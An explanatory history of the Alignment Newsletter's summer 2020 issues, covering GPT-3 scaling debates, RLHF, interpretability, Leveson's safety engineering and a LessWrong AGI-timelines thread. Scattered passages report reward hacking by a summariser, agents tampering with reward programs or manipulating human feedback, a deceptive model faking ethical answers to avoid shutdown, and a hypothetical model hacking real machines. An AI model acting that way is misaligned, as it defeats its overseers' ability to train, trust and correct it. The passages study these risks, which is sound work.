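# The Alignment Newsletter in August 2020, the GPT-3 debate and the LessWrong thread on AI timelines

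## The newsletter and the GPT-3 debate by the end of July 2020

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in April 2018 and wrote most of it. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. People working on alignment spent the summer arguing about whether larger models of the same kind would be enough for general intelligence, how soon someone could build them, and whether anyone would know how to direct them. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk had long been discussed, and some of it reached a wider readership through Shah's summaries.

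### The weekly issue

Each issue of the Alignment Newsletter opened with highlights, then covered other papers and posts under headings such as forecasting or AI strategy and policy. Each entry included the summariser's name and usually their signed opinion. Readers cite issues by number, so the issue of 29 July 2020 is AN #110. Shah wrote most of it, and two contributors, Sudhanshu and Zach, each summarised a machine learning paper. Robert Miles recorded an audio edition, and a public spreadsheet held every summary since the first issue.

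The highlight that week was about robotics rather than language models. Andreea Bobu, Marius Wiggert and colleagues studied robots whose designers leave out something that matters to the user, such as keeping a cup of water away from a laptop. In their method, the user gives a few demonstrations that start with the arm near the laptop and move steadily away, and these train a small neural network to measure the missing feature. Shah thought this used human feedback far more efficiently than inferring everything from behaviour.

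By the spring of 2021 the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers, up from 889 two years earlier, as Shah reported in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021). Even 889 was several times the number of people working in the field, so most readers were not doing the research they read about. Over the same two years, the share of recipients who clicked on any link fell from 10–15% to about 4%. Shah attributed this partly to a change in the summaries, from notices that a paper existed to explanations that people could read instead of the paper. Many subscribers therefore probably read Shah's summary of a post but not the post itself.

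Shah told readers that the choice of articles depended partly on how well they fitted Shah's own understanding of alignment, and asked them not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work. A post's absence from an issue is therefore weak evidence of what Shah thought of it, and even weaker evidence of what the field thought. The newsletter ran for at least two more years, since the latest episode listed for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is #173, from July 2022.

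### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word from the words before it, using a huge body of text taken mostly from the internet. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with about 1.5 billion for GPT-2 the year before. It was not trained specifically to translate or add. To get a translation, a user can write a prompt with three English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fourth English word. The most likely continuation is the French for the fourth word. The parameters stay fixed throughout, so any learning comes from the examples in the prompt.

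Arithmetic gave one of the clearest signs of what larger models could do. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, who wrote the paper on GPT-3, trained eight models of different sizes and gave each a few worked sums in the prompt. The largest got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half the two-digit additions right. To check whether the largest model had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their test problems and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, a mistake the model would not make if it were recalling memorised answers. The check makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a simple search can miss sums written in another form, such as calories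 added up in a diet article.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen drew the boldest conclusion, arguing in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that intelligence is just "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale nobody had yet reached. On this view, larger networks, more data and more computation will produce reasoning and the ability to learn new tasks, without researchers having to invent a separate mechanism for either.

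The case rested partly on a measured trend in which a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computation grows. GPT-3 landed on the curve set by smaller models. Gwern had expected the gains to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters and admitted to being surprised. The case also rested on a proposed explanation of why better prediction should lead to new abilities. Early in training, a network can lower its error by memorising, since a table of a few thousand sums takes less room than a general procedure for addition. But internet-scale text contains far more arithmetic than any such table can hold. Past some point, the most compact way to predict all those sums is to add, and training favours the parts of the network that do this. Gwern thought that GPT-3 had learned in the same way how to learn from examples in the prompt.

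The curves are much better evidence for the first part than for the second. They can be used to forecast prediction error, but nobody knew how to tell which abilities a given drop in error would bring. Gwern asked how anyone could predict what would emerge and when, and had no answer. So someone could accept every measurement in the GPT-3 paper and still doubt that the trend led to general intelligence.

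### Wentworth: the difficulty of asking

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong, started from the way people were fiddling with GPT-3 prompts that July. His post "Alignment As A Bottleneck To Usefulness Of GPT-3" separates two reasons for a bad answer. The first is capability, meaning that the model's text may poorly match what people would really write. The second, which Wentworth called alignment, is that even a perfect match may not contain what the user wants. For example, if someone types the statement of an unsolved theorem and then the word "Proof", a perfect imitation of human writing would continue with a failed attempt, because that is what people have written.

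Wentworth expected capability to remain the main limit for the immediate future, but he expected directing the model to become the limit soon after, because scaling improves capability without making models easier to direct. Directing them would be even harder where they became better than people, since there is no obvious way to ask a system trained to mimic humans to outdo them. He had made a more general version of this argument in "Alignment as Translation", which Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter (AN #94). There he argued that as AI systems come to know more, the main limit becomes the lack of an interface through which people can specify what they want done.

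Of the LessWrong posts about GPT-3 discussed here, AN #110 covered only this one, under forecasting. Shah's summary follows the steps above and adds the expectation that people would put far more effort into writing prompts, or into whatever replaced prompts as a way to steer the models. In a short opinion, Shah wrote that the "general point of this post seems clearly correct and worth pointing out" and looked forward to work on reliably applying such general methods to real tasks.

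The sharpest objection under the original post was that Wentworth had treated a product limitation as a deep problem. The commenter argued that GPT-3 completed text because OpenAI had chosen to offer it that way. With a few months of dedicated engineering, the company could offer an interface that took examples of inputs and desired outputs, collect users' verdicts on the results, and train on those verdicts. The commenter thought "alignment" was becoming a name for any gap between the current system and the ideal one.

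Wentworth answered that his definition rules this out, because it does not count a failure as an alignment failure if better prediction would fix it. He argued that a good enough model of people already contains everything there is to know about what they value. The hard part is pointing to those values in the model, and more examples help only with tasks that people can already express as examples. The two sides were to some extent talking about different tasks. The critic's engineering programme sounds sufficient for summarising an email, but it is much less clear what the examples would be for aligning a very powerful system with human values.

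### orthonormal: stages still to come

In "Developmental Stages of GPTs", the LessWrong user orthonormal compared the sequence of GPT models to a growing child. Orthonormal wrote that each GPT had shown kinds of ability that the one before lacked, and that causal inference and planning were plausible next stages. If those arrived in the same way, with no change of method, transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) might need "zero more cognitive breakthroughs". A LessWrong question from the same period, *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, quotes that phrase and orthonormal's rough guess that "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it".

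Gwern's account of arithmetic suggests how this could happen. A story or a news report is easier to predict for a model that represents what causes what, so training might produce such a model once simpler tricks stop improving its predictions. But this was an extrapolation from three models, and people disputed even the latest stage. Critics of the GPT-3 paper had pointed to its results on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. Scores improved when the prompt contained one example instead of none, then barely moved as more were added. If GPT-3 were learning the task from its prompt, more examples should have raised its scores further. The first example may instead mainly show the model which of its existing skills to use. That would still be useful, but it is a less impressive stage of development, and it fits Wentworth's description of a model that can do things people struggle to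 ask for.

### Jones: the money was already there

Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) is about budgets. Jones defines an overhang as a period in which people could already build transformative AI but haven't noticed, so that when someone does build it, it is far more capable than anyone expected. In July 2020, Jones worried that such an overhang existed and that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, on "timelines measured in months".

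Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computation, and perhaps another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and about the same on capital investment, so they could easily afford a billion dollars for a model a hundred times larger. Jones also thought the price per unit of computation could fall at least tenfold, since the $5 million figure was based on expensive chips running well below their top speed.

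Jones also discussed possible obstacles, and a commenter on the post pressed the most awkward one, that the published scaling curves could not all hold beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10^15 operations a second.) GPT-3 had used about 3,600, so the forecasts could hold up to only about three times that amount, far short of a hundred times. The commenter did not think this ruled out a much larger model, but expected data to run short before computing power did.

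Another commenter raised a more important objection by asking why Google, which had invented the underlying architecture, had not already trained such a model in secret. Gwern replied that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as some at OpenAI did. He said Google Brain was too practical to spend money on something so speculative, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence module by module, using the brain as a guide. If he was right, an affordable project could go unfunded for a long time.

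The next nine months went roughly that way. Jones then called the post "pretty 'shrill'", said events had fallen well short of those fears, and thought a hundredfold increase within the following 18 months very unlikely. Jones still believed in the overhang but had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled budgets. By 2022, Gwern judged that Google Brain and DeepMind had both "moved enormously towards scaling". Jones therefore seems to have been right about what companies could afford but wrong about how fast they would change their minds. That error matters for every forecast that depended on scaling GPT-3, including several in the LessWrong thread that August.

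### What became of the bottleneck

Wentworth's prediction held up at first. Through 2020 and 2021, writing prompts became a recognised skill, because the same model could fail or succeed at a task depending on how someone phrased it. But OpenAI was already developing a better method. In September 2020 it published work on summarising text, which AN #116 covered that month. The work started from almost the same complaint as Wentworth's, that a model trained to predict human writing learns to imitate people, while users want good answers.

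OpenAI first trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using short summaries the posters had written. About 80 contractors then compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one in each pair. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the summariser so that it scored well with the reward model, with a penalty for differing too much from its original version.

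A model of 1.3 billion parameters trained this way beat one of 12 billion that had only learned from the written examples, and the contractors preferred its summaries to those written by the Reddit posters themselves. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because contractors liked long summaries and the models learned to write them. Correcting for length cut the preference for a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter version from 70% to 65%. OpenAI also never tested spending the same money on better written examples. When the researchers loosened the penalty and optimised the summariser too hard for the reward model's score, its summaries deteriorated into abusive near-nonsense that the reward model still rated highly.

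OpenAI applied the same method to GPT-3 itself and released the result, InstructGPT, in January 2022. The company described the training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. This strongly supports Wentworth's diagnosis. The critic under his post was also right that engineering and user feedback would fix the everyday version of the problem, though it took about a year and a half instead of a few months.

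In 2025 and 2026, a user's phrasing seldom prevents a model from giving a competent answer. People state a task in ordinary language, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable results, such as code that has to pass tests. On such tasks, the gap between what a model can do and what a user can get out of it is probably small. The gap is harder to measure on messier work with no clear test of success, and the lack of a test also makes training harder. In 2020, OpenAI had listed this difficulty among the problems to take up next, citing questions whose answers would take a person hours of research to check.

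## What the August 2020 issues reported

The main items in the August issues dealt with questions that remain open no matter how well a model predicts text, such as whether anyone can interpret what a network has learned and whether a system that knows what people want will act on it. None of these items was about GPT-3, though a forecasting entry at the end of the month cited it as evidence.

### Reading a trained network

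Developers choose a neural network's layout and training data, but training sets its parameters, so nobody knows in advance what procedure it will learn. AN #111, of 5 August, summarised the Circuits project, in which Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI tried to work out the procedures an image classifier had learned. In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, they compared their tools to the early microscope and suggested that a closer look could start a new kind of inquiry, just as the microscope led to cellular biology and not only to more careful zoology.

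The project rests on three claims in *Zoom In*. The first is that features are the basic units of a network, and that each corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations. In the simplest case, a feature corresponds to one neuron that fires for one recognisable thing. The second is that weights, the parameters that connect neurons, join features into circuits that people can also study and understand. The third, which Olah and colleagues called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

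Their best-studied example is a family of ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that Google trained to label photographs. According to *Curve Detectors*, each neuron fires most strongly for a curve at one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover every orientation. Brightness, texture and colour have little effect. The curve detectors formed because they helped the network label photographs, although it was never trained specifically to find curves.

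The circuit behind the curve detectors builds up in stages. Early neurons detect small edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those, with positive weights from lines tangent to the curve. The ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, so an explanation of one mostly covers the rest. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, without looking at the originals. The resulting neurons responded approximately as the learned ones did across a range of curve sizes and orientations, but handled colour and texture less well.

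This is good evidence for the first two claims, at least for curves, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have produced a network that didn't work. Shah agreed, but pointed out how far the work was from language models. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has 3.5 million times as many. The evidence for universality was much weaker, mostly the informal observation that many vision networks learn similar features in their early layers.

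Later work still studied features and circuits but largely stopped looking for them in single neurons. A network can store more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, which researchers call superposition. As a result, one neuron can fire for several unrelated things. By 2023 the team behind the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, had concluded that superposition would not be easy to solve. They turned to dictionary learning, which looks for a large set of directions such that a few at a time add up to the network's activity. Researchers still treated features as directions, but finding those directions had become a separate research problem.

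In March 2025 the Transformer Circuits Thread published a method for tracing the steps a language model takes to answer a single prompt, and a study of the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much closer to the systems people worry about than a curve detector is, but an explanation of one response covers less than an explanation of a circuit that works the same way on every image. Universality is still unsettled, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists work on a broader range of models and model families among the remaining tasks.

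### Leveson on accidents

Shah devoted AN #112 to a book on conventional engineering, Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. Leveson writes mainly about aircraft, chemical plants and other machinery with some computer control. She argues that engineers in these fields have long treated safety as a matter of reliability, the probability that a machine does what its specification requires, even though a machine can be reliable without being safe, and vice versa.

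If a water tank has to hold water up to a certain pressure, thicker walls make it more reliable because it is less likely to rupture. But if it does rupture, the water comes out at a much higher pressure and does more damage. Software is a simpler example, since a program can follow its specification perfectly even when the specification is wrong.

People who take the reliability view also investigate accidents by tracing events backwards until they find something that departed from its specification, which they call the root cause. In 1995 the crew of American Airlines Flight 965, descending towards Cali in Colombia, was cleared to fly to a waypoint named Rozo, which their paper charts marked "R". One pilot entered R in the flight computer and selected the first entry in the list it displayed, which did not include Rozo. The plane turned towards the selected waypoint and hit a mountain.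 The official report blamed the pilots, partly for not going back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. Leveson pointed out that the computer's naming convention differed from the charts', and that it had stopped displaying the intermediate points on the route. On appeal, a court held the software manufacturer 17% liable.

Both accounts of the crash are accurate but incomplete. Leveson objects that the choice of one root cause depends more on the investigators than on the accident, and that investigators tend to stop when they reach a person who did something unexpected. Shah's favourite example was a report on a gas release. The investigators could find no clear reason for a 31-minute delay in responding to an alarm, but in the next sentence they explained that earlier alarms had always turned out to be minor.

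Leveson's replacement is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It starts from safety constraints, which are requirements on how the system may behave. Controllers enforce these constraints, and a controller may be a valve, a program, a pilot or a regulator. Higher-level controllers depend on lower-level ones. Each controller also needs a model of the process it controls, and many accidents happen because that model is wrong. On Flight 965, the crew believed the plane was heading for Rozo. An investigator using STAMP would ask what allowed that mistake, and also why nobody higher up had required the charts and the computer to use the same names, and would therefore find several things to fix at different levels.

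Shah expected this to help more with AI governance than with technical alignment, because a society adopting AI has the many interacting levels that Leveson's method needs, while a neural network is closer to a single unit. The Circuits work had revealed some hierarchy inside image classifiers, but Shah thought it did not yet provide a language for discussing advanced AI systems. Shah's own research aimed to get an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. In Leveson's terms that is one constraint, and Shah hoped it would be a useful building block for whatever other constraints society settled on.

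A reader who later worked through the book was more doubtful. The reader argued that people would probably have no part in an advanced system's optimisation, and wrote, "I highly doubt an AGI can be bounded by constraints." This seems right as an objection to containing a very capable system with rules alone. It is a much weaker objection to Leveson's constraints on organisations, where people still make the decisions. She wants safety designed in from the start, a dedicated team responsible for it, and deliberate checks on complacency when nothing has gone wrong for a while. The reader did find the material on safety culture broadly applicable.

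### Knowing the norms and acting on them

The following week's Alignment Newsletter, AN #113, opened with a paper about teaching norms to language models. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a dataset of about 100,000 short examples. They chose everyday cases on which most people agree rather than dilemmas.

The commonsense morality task asks whether an action, such as pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground, is acceptable. Another task asks whether a reason for treating someone differently is sound. For example, it is reasonable for a volunteer at a homeless shelter to stop giving Jenny extra food because she has found a job and a flat. Others ask whether a person deserves what they claim, whether an excuse justifies refusing a request, what duties come with a role such as teacher, and which character trait someone's behaviour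 expresses. In the last task, the model ranks scenarios from most to least pleasant.

A group of annotators in India matched the commonsense labels 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to unfamiliar idioms, but allowed that some could reflect different values.

Shah was pleased to see a paper on AI ethics that left the controversial questions for later, and saw its dataset as a test of what a model had already learned. The dataset's hundred thousand examples are very little compared with the text a language model trains on, so Shah guessed that further training on them would mostly bring out existing knowledge.

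In AN #113, Shah gave arguments on both sides of whether this work reduces the risk of human extinction. A model that understands what people want should be easier to align. But any system capable of causing extinction would already have to understand people very well, so the danger comes from one that understands human norms and doesn't care about them. Developers might use the dataset to train a model to care, but a deceptive model would also give the correct answers, because wrong ones could lead people to turn it off. Shah was uncertain about the paper's relevance to extinction risk, but called it the best work so far on getting AI systems to understand what people want.

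If a model that cares about the norms and a model that is pretending to care both get full marks, a high score can't be used to distinguish them. Some alignment researchers went further than Shah, saying they had always expected language models to give approved answers to simple ethical questions and had never thought that was the difficult part.

A model could also know the norms and break them without deceiving anyone. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a computer and tell it that everything is simulated, but a set-up mistake has connected the model to real machines. The model could presumably identify breaking into a stranger's computer as wrong, but a strong push to finish the task might keep it from checking whether it is breaking into one. ETHICS questions would not catch this, because they describe the situation in a sentence and ask for a judgement.

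### Wentworth: alignment by default

AN #113 also covered two posts by John Wentworth, whose post on GPT-3 had been in AN #110. The shorter one defends reasoning about systems with unlimited data and computation. Because both were growing quickly, Wentworth proposed working on the problems that would remain if they were unlimited. With enough of both, prediction is essentially solved, but someone still has to specify what to do with the predictions. Shah agreed.

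In the longer post, "Alignment By Default", Wentworth asked whether training might solve that remaining problem without anyone trying. He had argued in the GPT-3 discussion that a good model of people contains their values, but that somebody still has to find them there. The same problem arises with trees, but it turned out to be small because image networks commonly develop a simple internal signal for them. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, his term for a concept that summarises a lot about the world and that many different learners will therefore arrive at. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

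Wentworth thought the next step was less likely, giving it a 10–20% chance. In this step, developers train such a system further on some stand-in for human values, such as people's ratings of its behaviour, and the system scores well by using the representation of values it already has. He called this alignment by default. If his estimate assumes the first step has succeeded, the whole path has a probability of about 7–14%. He thought that when it works, people could safely use the system to design its successor.

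Much of the drop from 70% probably comes from using ratings as a stand-in for the real values. Raters make mistakes, and a system that learned to predict their ratings, mistakes included, would score at least as well as one that used the real values. Something similar happened that September with OpenAI's summariser, when training it for too long against the reward model produced text that scored well but that nobody wanted.

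Shah shared the optimism about natural abstractions but objected to using human values as the training target. Shah argued that human values are real enough for a network to learn but don't settle what to do in every situation, as disagreements among moral philosophers show. Shah also argued that a system that kept optimising for current values would diverge from people's values as the world changed. Shah preferred to train for something like being helpful to the user or to humanity, which also seemed to be a natural abstraction and would still make sense as values developed.

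This looks like the better target. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's judgements of how well it had followed instructions, was closer to it than to Wentworth's. But developers still need a stand-in for helpfulness, usually people's judgements, and a system can learn to please people instead of helping them.

### Two ways of avoiding the problem

Alex Flint's "Search versus design", also in AN #113, compares two ways of building machines. Deep learning searches for a machine that scores well. Engineers usually build a machine along with a story about why it works, which leaves out the details that users don't need. People who use a database, for example, can think about rows and tables and ignore how the disk stores them. Flint calls a story accurate if people who rely on it don't get surprised or hurt.

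Most interpretability work, including the work on curve detectors, produces the story after training, so training doesn't favour networks with simple and accurate stories. Flint proposed automating both halves of design, so that a system would produce the machine and its story together. Shah thought this was close to existing proposals in which an AI system explains its work to a person who checks it. The comparison seems fair, and both approaches share a difficulty, since the person has to be able to tell a true explanation from one that only sounds good.

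In AN #114, the Alignment Newsletter highlighted a technical report by Tom Everitt and a co-author on the incentives of idealised agents that reason perfectly about probabilities and try to collect as much reward as possible. If a program computes the reward, such an agent can gain by tampering with the program. Everitt's remedy is to have the agent imagine the future each plan would lead to and score it with its current reward function. Tampering then earns nothing extra, because the agent doesn't use the altered function to score the plan.

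The problem gets harder when the agent learns the reward from people, since it can then manipulate what they tell it. An agent that scores plans as if its current estimate of the reward were final has less reason to do this, but it often drops plans halfway as the estimate changes. An agent that anticipates the changes sticks to its plans, but has a reason to steer people's feedback towards rewards that are easy to get. An agent with a single model of both the world and the reward avoids both problems. It treats feedback as evidence about a reward it doesn't yet know, and manipulating the feedback would make it useless as evidence.

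Shah considered this last agent the clear winner, its only drawback being the computation it needs, but he worried about how much the guarantees depend on how one describes the situation. For example, a person can think better after a night's sleep. One could describe that as a change to the person's policy or as a fixed policy that takes tiredness into account, and the mathematics treats the two differently. The worry is serious for anyone who wants to apply the results to a trained network, where no part is labeled as the policy or the reward.

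### Forecasting at the end of August

Nicholas, another of the newsletter's contributors, wrote both forecasting entries. In AN #113 Nicholas summarised *Forecasting AI Progress*, in which Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi process, a structured way of collecting expert opinion. They asked experts open-ended questions about which research topics and methods mattered, then sent back a summary of the answers for the experts to comment on and discuss. Finally, the experts scored each question and method for importance and feasibility.

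The result was a list of things to study, with no dates for AGI. Experts wanted to know which indicators of progress are most useful, whether long-range technological forecasts have been any good, and how forecasts could help decision-makers. The strongest recommendation was to review the existing literature, since nobody had synthesized the work already done on many of these questions. Nicholas agreed, and recommended the paper to anyone starting out in the field.

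According to Nicholas's summary in AN #114, Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher at Google, now put a 10% chance on AGI by 2035 instead of 2045, and a 50% chance by 2045 instead of 2050. His 90% date was 2070. Nicholas had found the earlier forecast hard to understand because it put 40 percentage points in the five years from 2045 to 2050. The new forecast spread those points over the ten years from 2035 to 2045.

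Irpan's reasoning drew partly on GPT-3, the latest sign that models could learn from unlabelled text. He had thought that a shortage of labelled data, examples that people have marked with the right answer, might hold the field back, because the amount needed seemed to grow faster than computing power. Learning from unlabelled text answers that worry, but not the one a commenter had raised under Jones's post on the AI overhang, that the text itself would run short. Irpan also expected computation to matter more than he had before, and thought better software tools were speeding up research. He had also become less certain, because over five years some areas had moved faster than he expected and others slower.

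Nicholas agreed with most of this but thought early AGI was more likely than Irpan did, because hardware, tools and data looked set to improve over the next decade and the number of researchers looked set to grow. Shah had also come to think early AGI more likely, because GPT-3 made it seem less likely that general intelligence would need a specially designed training environment. Nicholas mainly objected that giving only three dates leaves readers to guess at everything between them, and thought forecasters should draw the whole probability curve, as Irpan had done separately.

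## The LessWrong thread on AI timelines, late August 2020

Nicholas complained in AN #114 that Irpan had given only three dates. By then, a LessWrong thread called *Forecasting Thread* was already collecting whole probability curves. Amanda Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Pace had started it, using Irpan's forecast as their example. LessWrong's *AI Timelines* index dates the thread to 22 August 2020. Ngo worked at Ought, an organisation that wanted to use machine learning to help people reason. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who writes about AI timelines, and Pace helped run LessWrong.

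### How the thread worked

Every answer had to be a forecast of when human-level AGI would arrive, and other readers could dispute it in the comments. Forecasters used Elicit, a tool Ought was developing. They divided the years from 2021 to 2100 into intervals of their choosing and gave each a probability, and Elicit turned the numbers into a curve. They could also assign probability to after 2100, which included "never". Each curve had its own link, so anyone could overlay forecasts to see where they differed.

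The organisers then averaged the curves, weighting each by the votes its answer had received. On 1 September this mixture had a median of 20 June 2047. It gave about a 30% chance of AGI by 2036 and about a 20% chance that AGI would come after 2100 or never. The most likely date was November 2033, more than 13 years before the median, because several people saw a real chance that existing methods would reach AGI quickly and otherwise expected a long wait.

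### Existing methods or a breakthrough

Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, set out this split most clearly. He counted a single model that can see, talk, act and reason as AGI, and gave a 25% chance to prosaic AGI, meaning AGI that developers reach by scaling and combining existing techniques. He expected a language model with human-level ability to take about two and a half years, adding vision to take about four more, and teaching the model to act in the world, for example by trading stocks or navigating web pages, to take about another two. This put his median for prosaic AGI in early 2029, within a range from 2024 to 2037.

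Perez gave the three stages a 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 chance of working, which multiply to 1/4. Multiplying them is right only if each figure assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. If the stages did not all work, AGI would need fundamental breakthroughs. Perez saw no good way to predict those, so he spread 60 percentage points evenly over the years to 2100 and assigned the remaining 15 to after 2100 or never. He had assigned only 5 points to that last outcome at first, but raised the figure after feedback from another researcher, Adam Gleave.

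One reader found the resulting peak around 2030 "really suspicious". Perez replied that it followed from his assumptions, since he thought scaling would either work within about 13 years or run into a limit. He gave scaling 25 percentage points over those 13 years, or almost 2 a year, on top of 0.75 a year for breakthroughs, so a year in that window was on average more than three times as likely as a year in the 2060s. The peak therefore depends on the assumption that scaling has only a short time in which to work. If scaling could succeed slowly, over 30 years, the same 25 points would be spread more thinly and the peak would be much lower.

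The drawing tool, Elicit, also changed Perez's forecast. He had meant the breakthrough years to be equally likely, but Elicit's smoothing made the later ones less likely, and he didn't notice at first. The curve he posted had a median of 2046, while the numbers he described would give a median of about 2054.

### How far hardware could go

Perez thought developers could make models about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 before moving data between chips became a serious obstacle. The LessWrong user Veedrac thought people were hugely underestimating how much further models could scale. Veedrac agreed that bandwidth was the problem. Enough solid-state storage for an enormous model would cost $40,000, but the whole array could deliver data only about as fast as a single graphics chip reads its own memory. Veedrac saw this as a limit of current products and thought new kinds of memory, denser packaging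 and optical connections could overcome it. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, in Veedrac's view, could plausibly reach ten million times GPT-3's size within 15 years.

Perez had taken the lower limit mostly from conversations with Tim Dettmers, who worked on fast algorithms for training large models. In his own forecast in the thread, Dettmers argued that AGI is physically impossible on classical computers, because nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, chips can shed only so much heat per unit of area, and signals can't travel faster than light. He thought building more chips wouldn't help for long, since sending data between them takes time, and doubling the number of processors sometimes made training slower. He expected about a hundredfold further gain from hardware, and a tenfold to hundredfold gain from better network designs.

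That left quantum computers. If the overhead of correcting their errors grew slowly enough, Dettmers expected them to overtake classical machines in 2035 and to be vastly more powerful by 2037. His curve therefore peaked at 2035–2037 and showed nothing afterwards until 2100, where he put the chance that quantum computing would fail and AGI would never come.

Veedrac answered the point about light with a thought experiment. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light travels about 1,500 km in that time, so a computer the size of the moon could match the brain's signalling speed. Another reader asked about the brain, which presumably works without quantum computing. Dettmers agreed, but said that silicon as dense as the brain would overheat, and that nobody could understand the brain's proteins well enough to build one biologically. This is a weaker claim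 than his original one. The brain shows that physics allows the computation, so his case depends on engineers being unable to reproduce it, which is much harder to establish for a whole century.

Dettmers also defined AGI strictly, as a system that makes no "silly" mistakes. He said he would largely agree with Perez if AGI could make some and only had to solve problems better than people on average. The two researchers agreed about the hardware but posted completely different curves, largely because they meant different things by AGI.

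### Counting from 1956

The forecaster datscilly relied mainly on an outside view, estimating from how long such things usually take and ignoring the details of the technology. Datscilly started from the rule that a thing has a 50% chance of lasting twice as long as it already has. AI research began with the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956, so in 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI.

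To get a full curve from the rule, suppose that 2020 is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole stretch from 1956 to AGI. If a fraction f of the stretch has passed, its total length is 64/f years. AGI arrives within the next t years if 64/f is at most 64 + t, in other words if f is at least 64/(64 + t). Since f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the probability of that is

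P(arrival within t years) = t/(64 + t).

This reaches a probability of 25% after about 21 years (2041), 50% after 64 (2084) and 75% after 192 (2212). It also leaves about an 11% chance of a wait of more than 500 years, close to what datscilly believed anyway. Datscilly then blended in a shorter estimate, 2028 to 2045, for the case where the current kind of machine learning is enough.

Under this formula, AGI is always more likely in the next few years than in any later period of the same length. It gives about 7% to the first five years and about 3% to the five years from 2050. A commenter objected that people knew enough about AI in 2020 to consider AGI less likely in the next few months or years than the formula implied. Another forecaster, NunoSempere, started from datscilly's curve and moved some of its early probability to later years for the same reason.

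The rule's estimate depends even more on how time is measured. One commenter suggested counting researcher-years instead of calendar years. Most AI researchers had been working for only about a decade, so by that measure the field was much younger and the rule would predict AGI much sooner. Gwern had once joked that this makes AGI permanently about 20 years away, because in a growing field most of the researchers who ever live will belong to the last generation before it succeeds. Another objection was that the rule ignores what is being predicted, so it would give the same dates for a machine as clever as a rat and for a superintelligence. That seems right, and it makes the rule more useful for checking overconfident forecasts than for making new ones.

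Perez did use it as a check. He later considered replacing his flat stretch of breakthrough years with datscilly's curve, and Ngo calculated that this would move Perez's median from 2046 to 2040. Perez thought the combination represented his beliefs better but looked rather optimistic. He suspected that it counted some routes to AGI twice, since a rule about AGI in general already includes the chance of reaching it by scaling.

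### Extrapolating trends or counting breakthroughs

Kokotajlo had the earliest median of the forecasts discussed here, late 2034, and gave AGI a 39% chance of arriving before 2030. His reasoning was close to Perez's, though he was slightly more confident in prosaic AGI. He thought that if five more orders of magnitude of computation were enough for transformative AI, it would probably arrive within about five years, because companies could already afford much of the increase. If it hadn't come by 2040, he gave it only about a 30% chance of ever coming, since by then research might have stagnated or a war might have derailed it.

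Pace's main objection was the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long projects take. He thought that even if the field was on the right track, AGI might need enormous projects with many details to get right, like building the Large Hadron Collider. Kokotajlo called that a "knife edge" case, because a giant project would decide the date only if AGI took between five and seven orders of magnitude. With fewer, companies could get there without such a project, and with more, AGI would have to wait for new ideas. Kokotajlo conceded that he probably hadn't allowed enough for delays. A year later he lowered his probability of AGI by 2025, having learned that larger models needed a great deal of software engineering and eventually new chip factories, but his median still moved earlier, to 2030.

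Sammy Martin, posting as SDM, started from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of four missing breakthroughs: human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own mental activity. Martin added two already achieved, efficient search by around the 1980s and image recognition by 2015. If larger GPT models brought language comprehension by 2025, AI would have three of the six after about six decades. At twice that speed, the other three would take about three more decades and arrive in the 2050s or a little earlier. Martin gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2030.

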